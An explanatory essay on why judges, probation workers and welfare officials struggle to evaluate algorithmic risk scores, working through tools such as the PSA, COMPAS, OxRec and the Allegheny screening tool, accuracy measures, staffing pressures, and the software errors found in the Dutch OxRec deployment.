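# Why judges and welfare officials struggle to assess algorithmic risk scores

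## What a risk score says and who has to judge it

An algorithmic risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a future event is, computed from recorded facts about a person. Criminal courts consult these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, what sentence to impose and when to grant parole. Probation services include them in the advice they write for judges. Child protection offices use them to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and benefit agencies use them to flag claims that may be fraudulent. A judge or official usually makes the final decision, and agencies present that person as the safeguard against the algorithm's errors.

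Scores of this kind are common in American courts. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a national scan in which about two thirds of the surveyed counties reported using one before trial. According to APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), nearly half of jurisdictions had introduced a tool in the five years before a 2019 survey.

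Four tools recur in the research. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that estimates the risk of reoffending, and its vendor, Equivant, has published little about how it works. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or face a new arrest. OxRec, developed by Oxford University, estimates reoffending for the Dutch probation services, which ran it about 44,000 times a year. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reports that they suspended it in February 2026 after an inspectorate found errors in the software. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect for the call screeners who decide which ones to investigate. It has been in use since 2016 in the Pennsylvania county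 that includes Pittsburgh.

### From recorded facts to a category on a screen

The PSA is the easiest of the four to follow, because its whole formula is public. *How the PSA Works*, a guide published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Each factor carries a fixed number of points, which differs across the three outcomes the tool predicts: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

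A hypothetical 22-year-old is arrested for theft while another charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, missed one court date last year, and has never served a jail sentence. Under *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), his new-arrest score includes 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed court date. His total is 7 out of a possible 13, which a table converts to 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. His failure-to-appear score, calculated the same way, is 4. The tool reports the risk of violence only as a flag, which appears at 4 points. He has 2, but an arrest for assault would have added 2 more and triggered the flag. If he had been a year older, his new-arrest score would have been 4 instead of 5.

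Software does this sum. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand and requires each report to list the nine factor results along with the three scores. A locally written table, the Release Conditions Matrix, then matches the scores to conditions of release. The judge sees the resulting recommendation but can disregard it, as Chohlas-Wood noted in an introduction to these tools for the Brookings Institution. The judge does not see a probability, because a 5 is a position on a six-step scale. Someone has to look up local outcomes to learn what share of the people who score 5 are arrested again.

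OxRec displays probabilities as well as risk categories. A probation worker answers 13 multiple-choice questions about topics such as age, earlier offences, education and health. The software weights and adds the answers to calculate the percentage probability of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each within one year and within two. It then classes the two-year figures as low, medium or high. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, general reoffending counts as medium risk from 30% and high from 50%, while a 30% probability of violent reoffending already counts as high. The percentages and categories both go into an appendix to the advisory report, which the suspect, the prosecutor and the judge receive.

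Such a cut-off, or threshold, is the score above which an agency treats a person as high risk. The register's entry describes OxRec's cut-offs as scientifically based. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, hold that the choice of a threshold is normative, which seems right. Research can establish how many people with a score of 30% reoffend, but it cannot settle how many non-reoffenders a court may treat as dangerous in order to catch the people who would reoffend.

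Allegheny County's practice shows how policy shapes the use of a risk score. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the AFST, which used 126 weighted variables from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. It ranked referrals from 1 to 20, with 5% of referrals at each score and the riskiest 5% at 20. A referral could fall under a "low-risk protocol", which recommended not investigating, if it scored below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. By April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), the protocol covered scores up to 12 and included families whose youngest child was 7. A score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household triggers a "high-risk protocol". Under both protocols, the screener sees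 the protocol's name instead of the score, and the application preselects the matching decision. A supervisor can override the score's recommendation by reversing that decision, and the county reports that supervisors do so regularly.

All these tools predict a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the outcome people care about. Court tools predict arrests or convictions as a proxy for crime, although many crimes never reach the police and the number of arrests depends partly on how many officers a district has. The AFST predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that such a model may be predicting how the child protection system responds to a family rather than how much danger the child is in. They therefore compared the scores with hospital records and found that the odds of a hospital visit for injury were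 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk referrals as for the rest. This is some reassurance, though the link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89).

### Mostly simple formulas

Most of the risk tools that justice systems use are much simpler than the term "artificial intelligence", which is often applied to them in public debate, suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the outside also got something close to a weighted sum. Machine learning, in which a computer searches many possible models for the one that best fits past data, is rare in this field, and the review found only one case in use, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole.

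One likely reason more elaborate methods add little is that there is little for them to find in the data. They do best with rich material such as images or text, whereas a criminal risk tool uses a short list of facts. Even in Allegheny County, which had hundreds of candidate variables, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that two machine-learning methods performed only about as well as LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak predictors. The county chose LASSO partly because a plain set of weights is easier to install and debug.

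A simple formula can still be hard to judge, because the difficulty lies mostly in what its errors look like across many cases.

### One thousand defendants

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and the police rearrest 200 of them before trial. The base rate, which is how common the predicted event is in the whole group, is 20%. A tool flags 250 of the defendants as high risk, including 100 of the 200 who are later rearrested.

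| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 650 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the people the tool flags, 60% are not rearrested. It misses half of those who are rearrested and wrongly flags 150 of the 800 who are not, or 18.75%. All three figures describe the same tool, so a vendor or a critic can quote whichever supports their case. The tool is still informative, since 40% of the people it flags are rearrested, compared with about 13% of the others. The share of correct predictions is the most familiar measure but the least useful here, because the tool is right in 750 cases out of 1,000, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right in 800.

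If the court keeps the same formula but lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 400 people, the tool catches 140 of the 200. It misses 60 rearrests instead of 100, but it wrongly flags 260 people instead of 150. Whether a court prefers the lower threshold depends on how much it minds missed rearrests compared with needless detention.

The base rate matters just as much, and people overlook it more easily. Suppose the same tool, with its original threshold, is applied to a rarer event that occurs for 50 in 1,000 defendants. If it still catches half of those 50 and still wrongly flags 18.75% of everyone else, it catches 25 people and wrongly flags 178, so about 88% of its flags are false alarms. This is why a flag for violence, which is rarer than arrest in general, should be read differently from a flag for any new arrest.

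The same arithmetic underlies the best-known dispute in the field. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, more often than white ones. Other researchers replied, as Chohlas-Wood recounts, that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both claims can be true, because when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups cannot also have the same error rates in both.

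Two other measures do not need a threshold. One is calibration, which is how closely predicted rates match actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the event. In the example, 40% of the 250 flagged defendants have the event, so the tool would be well calibrated for them if it assigned them an average risk of 40%. If it assigned them an average of 60%, it would overstate their risk by half, even though it flagged the same people.

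AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who experiences the predicted event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the two thresholds above divide the 1,000 defendants into three bands, and two people in the same band count as half, the AUC is 0.70. Because AUC does not depend on the actual percentages, a tool can rank people fairly well and still report risks that are far too high.

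### What reviews of accuracy have found

An AUC of 0.70 is typical of real tools. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reports AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 across the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. Although the ranges are similar, Desmarais and colleagues call their results mostly "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs "poor to moderate". There is no agreed scale for which AUCs count as "good", so a judge who hears only that a tool has "good" validity learns little about how well it predicts.

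The sentencing review gives other reasons for caution. Tools appeared to perform better in small studies and in those co-written by a developer, and 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for assessing sexual offenders. In one of them, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. OxRec displays a percentage, but researchers on sentencing tools have rarely checked whether predicted percentages match actual reoffending rates.

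The AFST's developers published the fuller figures, which resemble the invented example. In test data on referrals that the county had investigated, the chosen model had an AUC of 0.76 and put 23.8% of referrals under the high-risk protocol. A child entered care within two years in 47.6% of those high-risk referrals. The protocol covered 53.7% of all the referrals in which a child entered care in that time. A screener who treats every high-risk notice as a correct forecast of removal will therefore be wrong slightly more than half the time.

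### The official's position

The documents that accompany these tools assign the job of checking for such errors to people who had no part in building the scores. APPR states that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion, the Dutch register states that the probation worker always makes the final choice, and Allegheny County describes its tool as complementing human decision-making.

This situation is called expertise asymmetry, the gap between those who know how a score is built and those who know the case and must decide it. The statistician knows the weights, the error rates and the weaknesses in the data, but has never met the family. The judge or caseworker has the file and the person at hand, but may know nothing about the formula. Call screeners in Allegheny County, for example, told interviewers that they did not know which data went into the AFST or how much each item counted.

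Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a fixed function of the recorded facts X, and the official's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant information that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse, and ε stands for noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. The official can improve on the tool only by using U, but every attempt to do so also lets in some ε, and the two are hard to tell apart in a single case.

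Their review also separates three questions that debates about risk scores often confuse. The first is whether the score predicts well. Validation, which means testing a tool's predictions against real outcomes in the population where it is used, can answer this, and the AUCs above are evidence on it. The second is whether the score predicts better than the official would alone. An AUC of 0.70 can't answer this because it describes only the tool. Studies comparing judges with algorithms report mixed results, and the comparison is difficult because courts never learn what the people they detained would have done if released. The third is whether the official decides better with the score than without it. A tool could predict better than every judge in a county and still fail to improve decisions if the judges ignore it or override it in the wrong cases. A mediocre tool could help if its users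 recognised its mistakes. To find out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the score. They also need a standard for "better" that goes beyond prediction, because a sentencing judge also weighs punishment and deterrence, and a forecast of rearrest is irrelevant to those.

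## Why courts and agencies adopt scores when staff and money are short

Many offices that use scores have too little time to check them against individual cases. The same shortage is a common explanation for why they adopted scores. An agency receives more cases than its staff can examine, so it brings in a tool that ranks them, and staff concentrate on the cases near the top. The agency then plans its work around the ranking until it can no longer manage without the tool.

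Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month and its staff have 500 hours to read them, or 30 minutes for each. The office adopts a tool that ranks the reports, and staff examine only the top 250. They can now spend two hours on each, which gives them more time to question its score. If managers then cut staff time to 250 hours, each of those reports gets one hour. If the tool later fails, the office must go back to reading all 1,000 reports, with 15 minutes for each, half the original time.

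A tool can leave officials with more or less time to check it, depending on how the agency uses the hours saved. Some of the ranking's errors also go unnoticed, because officials learn of a mistake among the 750 unread reports only if something later goes wrong.

Some of the time pressure comes from clerical work, which Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons and supervision agencies, cites to argue for its products. Its representative Jacoby says in Upworthy Science's *New tech for prison reform spreads to 11 states* that corrections officers must check 21 requirements across five databases to establish whether one person is eligible for release. An officer responsible for 90 to 100 people would have to make about 2,000 checks. Although this account comes from a supplier, it is a good argument for software that looks things up. It is a weaker argument for software that predicts,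 because an officer can confirm an eligibility rule against the record in minutes, but no record shows whether a forecast about one person is right.

### Michigan's prison pilot

Michigan's prisons plan to make predictions with help from Recidiviz. The state's Department of Corrections will start testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, Mathews reported in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (2026). The department holds about 32,000 people and sorts the general population into four security levels: I, II, IV and V. The level determines how freely prisoners can move, how closely staff watch them and what they can do each day. Prisoners at the lower levels may have more access to vocational training or higher education.

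The Michigan Department of Corrections is badly short of staff. WOWO's *Long Shifts, High Turnover Strain Michigan Prison Workers* gives vacancy rates of up to one post in three in the Upper Peninsula, the state's sparsely populated north, where former officers describe mandatory 16-hour shifts. The department has raised starting pay at five prisons there by $10,000 a year (Keenan-Kurgan, *Advocates*, 2026). It also closed a housing unit, citing lower demand for the beds and vacancies it could not fill (Michigan Department of Corrections, *MDOC increases high security beds and closes housing unit*, 2026). Officers had hoped that access to the state police pension plan would attract recruits, but Governor Gretchen Whitmer vetoed the necessary bills (Link, *Whitmer pushes pension plan to relieve prison staff shortage, despite her veto*, 2026).

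Michigan's corrections department gives violence, rather than a shortage of officers, as its reason for adopting a classification algorithm. Its announcement cites a 77% rise in assaults on staff in American prisons between 2019 and 2024, and a 54% rise in assaults between prisoners. CBS News' *Michigan launches "safe prisons" initiative amid growing assaults and concerns* reports 355 assaults on prison employees in Michigan in 2025, up from 299 the year before. A shortage of officers may contribute to that violence, and the department put classification and recruitment into the same safety programme. But a classification tool does not obviously reduce the need for staff. Higher security levels need closer supervision, so a tool that moved more prisoners up would increase the demand for officers.

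The clearest saving would be in the reviews. Staff now collect the inputs on a schedule, while the new system will draw on data in real time and allow continuous review. A Russian-language report, *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности*, adds that committees appointed by each warden have made the decisions until now, but its account of the old procedure may be unreliable because it gives the wrong number of security levels.

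The department expects the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately. It has not explained how it calculated that figure or whether the tool will decide a prisoner's level or only advise staff, according to reporting by the news site Futurism, relayed in bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*. Without an explanation, a 30% improvement in the invented court tool described earlier could mean catching 130 of the 200 rearrested defendants instead of 100 with the same number of flags, cutting false alarms from 150 to 105, or, if the figure refers to the tool's advantage over guessing, raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.76.

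Even a real improvement could leave most flags wrong, because recorded violence is rare. In 2025 there were 527 assaults on prisoners and 355 on employees, a total of 882, or about 28 for every 1,000 prisoners. Suppose a different prisoner committed each assault, and a tool catches 65% of those prisoners while wrongly flagging 18.75% of everyone else. It would flag about 200 of every 1,000 prisoners, of whom about 18 would commit an assault that year. The real tool may do better or worse, but a warden can't tell which from the "30%" figure alone.

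The department says it will use the pilot to see how well the tool performs before considering wider use, which is the right order. The results will be hard to interpret, though, because the classification itself affects the outcome. If prisoners whom the tool places in level V commit few assaults, the tool may have overestimated their risk, or the restrictions at that level may have prevented violence.

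A more accurate score would not relieve the shortage of secure housing either. Byron Osborn, president of the officers' union, says in WOWO's *Correctional Officers Cite Assaults, Mandatory Overtime After Pension Bills Are Rejected* that the department houses some level V prisoners in a level IV prison because it lacks high-security beds. According to Dailey (2026), in *Michigan Department of Corrections to add over 800 high-security beds*, the department is adding 870 such beds, but more than 400 of them will be in new units that it aims to finish by 2030. Until then, the number of beds will in effect help set the threshold for high-security housing, whatever level the tool recommends.

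### The backlog argument in California

Courts in California are testing AI "clerks" that summarise motions and draft rulings. These tools don't produce risk scores, but their supporters cite shortages much more openly than Michigan's prisons do. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave half a dozen civil judges access to software from the company Learned Hand. Court officials present the software partly as a way to clear backlogs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026).

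The workload is large. In its announcement of the partnership, Learned Hand counts about 1.2 million filings a year and nearly 600 judicial officers, or roughly 2,000 filings per officer. This ratio doesn't measure delay, since some filings take minutes and others weeks. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, recalls that when he was a law clerk, cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he could not find five free hours to read the motions. He told CalMatters that courts might be able to hire more people, but not enough to keep up with the growth he expects in filings.

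Klapper attributes part of that growth to chatbots, which help people without lawyers to sue. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* provides some evidence that such people use them. It describes a Stanford University study of two counties, in which more than a third of this year's civil suits outside debt collection showed signs of AI use. But some of these suits might have been filed without a chatbot, so the study does not establish how many are additional.

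The pilot can do little about the backlog yet. It involves only half a dozen judges, about 1% of the court's judicial officers. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions it has already decided and is "several months, if not years" from putting it into use. Old motions are a sensible way to begin, because the court can compare the tool's drafts with rulings that judges reached without it. The contract also permits tests on live cases, and the Los Angeles Times reported that judges must review and edit the drafts before adopting them as tentative rulings.

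A shortage of staff and money may also lead a court to use a tool more widely. The contract allows the court to try the software on motions to suppress evidence and on applications from convicted people seeking relief. One judge told CalMatters that, at a luncheon in March, two colleagues who lead the court's criminal branch had suggested also using it on petitions from prisoners who argue that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. California courts are handling a wave of these petitions, and the tool could draft a tentative decision on each. The court's executive officer denies any plan to do this. Such petitions are hard to summarise, and a judge who relied on the draft to save time would be less likely to notice what it had left out.

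### Who has time to test the tool

Checking a risk score also takes staff. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate's report on risk tools in the probation services, explains how to test a two-year forecast of reoffending. Someone must gather the records of people from at least two years ago, score them all, and compare the scores with whether those people reoffended. This requires linked data, an analyst and a willingness to repeat the test as the population changes. An agency that cannot cover its caseload will find it hard to spare anyone for work that does not reduce that caseload.

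The Dutch probation services relied on four risk tools built by outside researchers and had no consistent policy for validating them. The only Dutch test of Static-99R, a tool for assessing male sexual offenders, used data from 1995 to 2002, and its two companion tools had no Dutch validation. OxRec had been tested on Dutch data before the services adopted it, but they installed it with errors that went unnoticed from 2018 until the inspectorate examined the software in 2025.

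This pattern fits the resource argument, though the inspectorate blames a lack of direction by managers rather than a lack of money. But after its warning, the services asked the justice ministry to fund a programme of improvements, which suggests their ordinary budgets did not cover the work.

When an agency cannot test a tool itself, it depends on the supplier's word. The company Learned Hand says it tests its software for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilots. Court officials in Los Angeles would not describe in detail how they will judge whether the tool is safe enough for criminal and family cases. Sentencing tools appeared to perform better in studies that a developer had co-written, so developers' own tests deserve particular care.

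Michigan's relationship with Recidiviz shows how a state can come to depend on an outside organization through small, reasonable steps. MeriTalk SLG reported on an earlier partnership that would use the nonprofit's open-source platform to keep reoffending low "at no additional cost to the state". The Michigan Department of Corrections then adopted a Recidiviz tool for supervising people in the community. Recidiviz gave the department an award in 2024 for promoting that tool (Michigan Department of Corrections, 2024), and in 2025 the department engaged Recidiviz to help redesign prison classification.

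Recidiviz gives its clients prizes for using its software, so it cannot also be the independent check on whether the software works. None of this is evidence that the software is bad. Recidiviz has no shareholders, and its open code allows outsiders to look for errors. The low price also makes the software easy for an agency to accept when money is short, but the agency has to pay for testing later.

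### What it takes to switch a tool off

The inspectorate told the heads of the Dutch probation services about its first findings in July 2025. It thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the services could not fix the errors quickly, but understood from them that suspension would have "very adverse" operational effects. The services repaired one of the errors that autumn and paused the tool on 12 February 2026. In the roughly seven months between the warning and the pause, probation workers would have run OxRec about 25,000 times at its usual rate of 44,000 uses a year.

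Struijs, a member of parliament for 50PLUS, asked why nobody had stopped the use of OxRec sooner. The state secretary for justice replied that a pause affected the daily work of many probation workers (Tweede Kamer, 2026). According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), workers now write their advice from a structured questionnaire instead, and safeguards such as review by a colleague protect its quality. If a colleague spent half an hour reviewing each of the 44,000 cases, the reviews would take 22,000 hours a year, the work of about 14 full-time staff. The ministry intends to bring OxRec back once the probation services have made all the improvements, because it considers the tool good for efficiency and consistency.

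The delay is good evidence that the services depended on OxRec, but weaker evidence that they were short of staff or money. They had made OxRec a compulsory part of every advisory report, and changing a compulsory step takes planning even in a well-staffed organisation. They also kept advising the courts without it, so "very adverse" may have overstated the difficulty. The inspectorate did not investigate that claim.

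### Other reasons to adopt a score

The evidence that shortages cause agencies to adopt scores is therefore weaker than the evidence that shortages exist. In California, the evidence for a causal link is mostly testimony from court leaders seeking help and a founder with a  product to sell them. In Michigan, the shortage is well documented, but the department does not give it as the reason for the pilot. A proper test would compare similar agencies to see whether those with heavier caseloads adopted tools earlier, or check whether agencies dropped their tools when staffing recovered.

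The Dutch services gave the inspectorate reasons that would apply even to an agency with plenty of staff. They wanted advice to follow a common structure and to rely less on gut feeling and unconscious bias. Probation workers also seldom learn whether the people they assessed reoffended, so a score based on similar people gives them a form of feedback. The services also cited scientific research and official recommendations. One of the recommendations dates from 2021, three years after they adopted OxRec, so it may help explain why they kept the tool but not why they adopted it.

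Some motives for adopting scores are hard to separate from saving money. A 2011 Kentucky law, for instance, made judges consider a risk score before trial as part of an effort to jail fewer people. Supporters of such a law can be motivated by a belief that courts detain too many defendants or by a county's need to cut the costs of a crowded jail. Savings were a more explicit aim in some benefit systems, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme for reclaiming welfare payments.

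Protection from blame is another plausible motive, since an official who followed a score can point to it if the case ends badly. Agencies have little reason to admit this, so it is hard to document. Dutch officials did think about blame after OxRec failed. In its letter, the ministry said one reason to use the tool carefully was that probation workers should not have to answer for using it. An internal note, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), warned the state secretary to expect political attention. By then, officials had to defend the score instead of being protected by it.

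## What a user would have to check, and how the Dutch probation score went wrong

An official who doubts a score has to work out where it might have gone wrong. The fault may lie in the event the tool predicts, the data behind it, the facts someone entered about this person, the weights, the way the tool combines facts, the threshold or the software. Detecting each fault requires different evidence, and a single case file contains little of it. OxRec, the Dutch probation score, had several of these faults.

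### The predicted event and the data behind it

A tool can predict rearrest accurately and still mislead a judge about reoffending. If police patrol one district more than another, two people who offend at the same rate will face different chances of arrest, and a tool that gives them different scores will be right about the arrests. Its AUC and calibration will look sound because researchers calculate both against the same arrest records. Researchers can detect the problem only with a separate record of behaviour, such as a survey of self-reported offences or the hospital data that the AFST's developers used. A judge can learn from a manual which event the tool predicts, but can't tell from the defendant's file how many similar people offended and escaped arrest.

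A formula may also predict well for the people whose records were used to build it and badly for others. A probation worker who reads that OxRec's weights come from Swedish prisoners has reason to be wary, but doesn't know whether a client's 36% should be 30% or 42%. Seeing whether the client reoffends won't settle it, because a 36% risk is compatible with either outcome.

Even a long career gives a worker only weak evidence about whether a tool's risk scores are accurate. Suppose a worker followed 100 clients who each had a stated risk of 20%. If the tool was perfectly calibrated, between 12 and 28 of them would usually reoffend. A true rate of 25% would also usually produce a count in that range. An agency can distinguish these rates by pooling the outcomes of many hundreds of people, which no individual worker can do.

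### The facts entered about one person

Officials are best placed to check the facts about the person they are assessing. The 22-year-old in the earlier PSA example received 3 of his 7 points for a pending charge. If a prosecutor had dropped that charge but the court's database still listed it, his lawyer could prove the error with one document. A caseworker who has visited a family may know that a recorded address or diagnosis is out of date.

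Knowing the person does not help a user notice that a question's definition has changed. OxRec asks whether someone works. When its developers estimated the weights, they counted people as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch probation services also count volunteers and parents who look after their children, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the justice inspectorate's report. A probation worker who follows the instructions will therefore enter a full-time mother as employed, and the formula will apply a weight derived from people with paid jobs. The Dutch definitions differ from the originals for 11 of the 13 questions. A user would have to compare the on-screen instructions with the supplement to a scientific paper to discover this.

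### Weights and combinations

To check the weight given to a fact about a person, someone has to compare many people for whom that fact is true with similar people for whom it isn't. An official can at least judge whether a weight looks odd if the software displays it. Static-99R, the tool for sexual offenders, shows Dutch probation workers the points for each answer, so they can see what raised a score. OxRec's developers have published its weights, but the inspectorate found that the tool shows probation workers only the result.

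Weights also depend on one another. If drug misuse and unemployment often occur together, a formula that includes both divides the extra risk between them. If an agency drops the question about work, part of that question's weight should shift to drug misuse, and the agency has to re-estimate the whole formula to find the new weight.

The effect of one fact can also depend on another, which is called a feature interaction. Suppose 10% of people reoffend when neither of two facts applies to them, 20% when only one does, and 60% when both do. Each fact alone adds 10 percentage points, so adding the separate effects gives a person with both facts a risk of 30%, half the real figure. Many tools add their weights on a different scale and then convert the total to a probability. From the same 10% and 20%, a logistic formula would give 36% and a formula of OxRec's type about 38%, which are closer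 to 60% but still far below it.

An official who meets such a person sees a plausible risk score of 30% and nothing that contradicts it. Seeing five similar clients would hardly help, because even if the true risk were 30%, there would be about a one-in-six chance that three or more of them reoffended. The official would also have to know which combination of facts to watch, and twenty yes-or-no facts form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 groups of three.

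Simple additive tools contain few or no interactions, which makes them easy to follow, but they may miss combinations that matter. Opacity is therefore only part of the difficulty. A judge who knows the whole PSA formula can explain why a defendant scored 5 but still doesn't know whether police rearrest people with the defendant's combination of facts as often as they rearrest others who score 5.

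### Thresholds and software

A user can check a threshold if the agency publishes it, and a percentage shows how close a case is to it. OxRec classes a client at 49% as medium risk and a client at 50% as high risk, but an attentive worker may discount that difference. It is harder to judge whether 50% is the right threshold. To do that, a user needs counts of missed cases and false alarms at other possible thresholds, as in the example of the 1,000 defendants.

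Risk labels can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake, because tools define the same label differently. "High" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on Static-99R, but at 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violent reoffending on OxRec. Dutch probation workers use both tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. Static-99R gives them no percentage, and the inspectorate saw a risk that they would misread its categories.

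Unlike most faults in a risk score, a software error can be detected from a single case. Someone with the published formula can work out the score by hand and compare it with the one on the screen. If they differ, either the hand calculation or the program is wrong. This check requires no outcome data or two-year wait, but probation workers would need the formula, some mathematics and a reason to suspect the program, none of which their job provides.

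### A Swedish formula for Dutch clients

Researchers at Oxford University published OxRec in 2016. They had estimated its weights from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation services applied the tool to a broader group that included suspects and convicted people who had not gone to prison.

Before adopting OxRec, the services asked its developers to test it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch group used more drugs and had committed more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less, so the formula greatly overstated their risk. The researchers thought differences between the groups and between the definitions might have weakened the predictions.

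The developers multiplied every prediction by a constant factor, which corrected the average but kept the Swedish weights. If drug misuse adds less risk in the Netherlands than in Sweden, for instance, people who misuse drugs will still score too high compared with everyone else.

The Dutch version also omits two of the original questions. The services removed migration background because using it would have breached the constitutional ban on discrimination. The software instead gives every client 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The Dutch data contained nothing on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scores every client as not having it.

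Researchers commonly make such substitutions when they test a formula on a whole population, where the errors can average out, but for an individual they produce a wrong answer. A client with psychosis gets a score that is too low, and a worker who knows about the illness has nowhere to enter it. The inspectorate says the services could have had the formula re-estimated, with either the data from the Dutch test or the answers their staff had entered since 2018, but they did neither.

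### Three errors in the installed version

In 2025 the inspectorate examined the code and found three errors that dated from OxRec's introduction in 2018. OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for people who are not in prison, and in the most serious error, the software applied each formula to the wrong group. As a result, it underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for the others.

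The software also wrongly treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. Because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, these people got the right formula by accident. Repairing only the swap would therefore have given them the wrong one. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the services repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other adjustments, but the ministry did not say in its letter to parliament whether these included the six-month rule.

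The remaining error was in the weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending. The published value is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. According to an annex to the inspectorate's report, the formula is a Cox regression, which estimates the rate at which an event happens over time. Each answer raises or lowers a total, which determines how much the formula multiplies a basic rate of reoffending. A weight of 0.571 multiplies the rate by 1.77 and a weight of 0.512 multiplies it by 1.67, so the error lowered the estimated rate for people who misuse drugs by about 6%.

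This error could change a score by at most about two percentage points. A person whose risk should have been 50%, for example, would have received about 48%. On its own, the error would have changed the category only of clients just above a threshold, so the swap and the missing questions must account for most of the damage.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the combined effect of the faults, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It scored each one twice, once with the correct formula and once the way the Dutch software did.

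| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations with risk set too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | over 15 points | about 5 points |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

This is the source of the most widely quoted findings, that OxRec would have given a different category in about 21% of cases for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. Swapping the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners caused smaller errors for violent reoffending because the two formulas are more alike for that outcome.

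However, the percentages are shares of answer combinations, not of clients. The methods annex includes no mention of weighting combinations by how often they occur, so one that fits thousands of clients apparently counted no more than one that fits nobody. When all combinations count equally, half of the imaginary people are women, although most people in the criminal courts are men. Multiplying 21% by the roughly 43,500 uses a year gives about 9,000 wrong categories, but the real number could be much lower or higher.

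Even the usual direction of the errors is uncertain. ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* reported that the system often set the risk too low, which is a fair summary of the simulation. But three of OxRec's four answers for length of detention are six months or more. If each answer appeared equally often, three quarters of the imaginary people were longer-term prisoners, the group whose risk the swap lowered. The simulation found general risk too low in the same share of combinations.

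The match may be partly a coincidence, since ignoring severe mental illness also lowers scores. But the real caseload includes suspects and convicted people who did not go to prison, and the swap raised their scores, so the tool may have overstated risk among actual clients more often than the simulation suggests.

Part of the simulation's 21% comes not from software errors but from a question that the services had deliberately dropped to avoid discrimination. The simulation's version of the Dutch software left out migration background and severe mental illness, while the correct version included them. Fixing the code would therefore not remove that part of the 21%.

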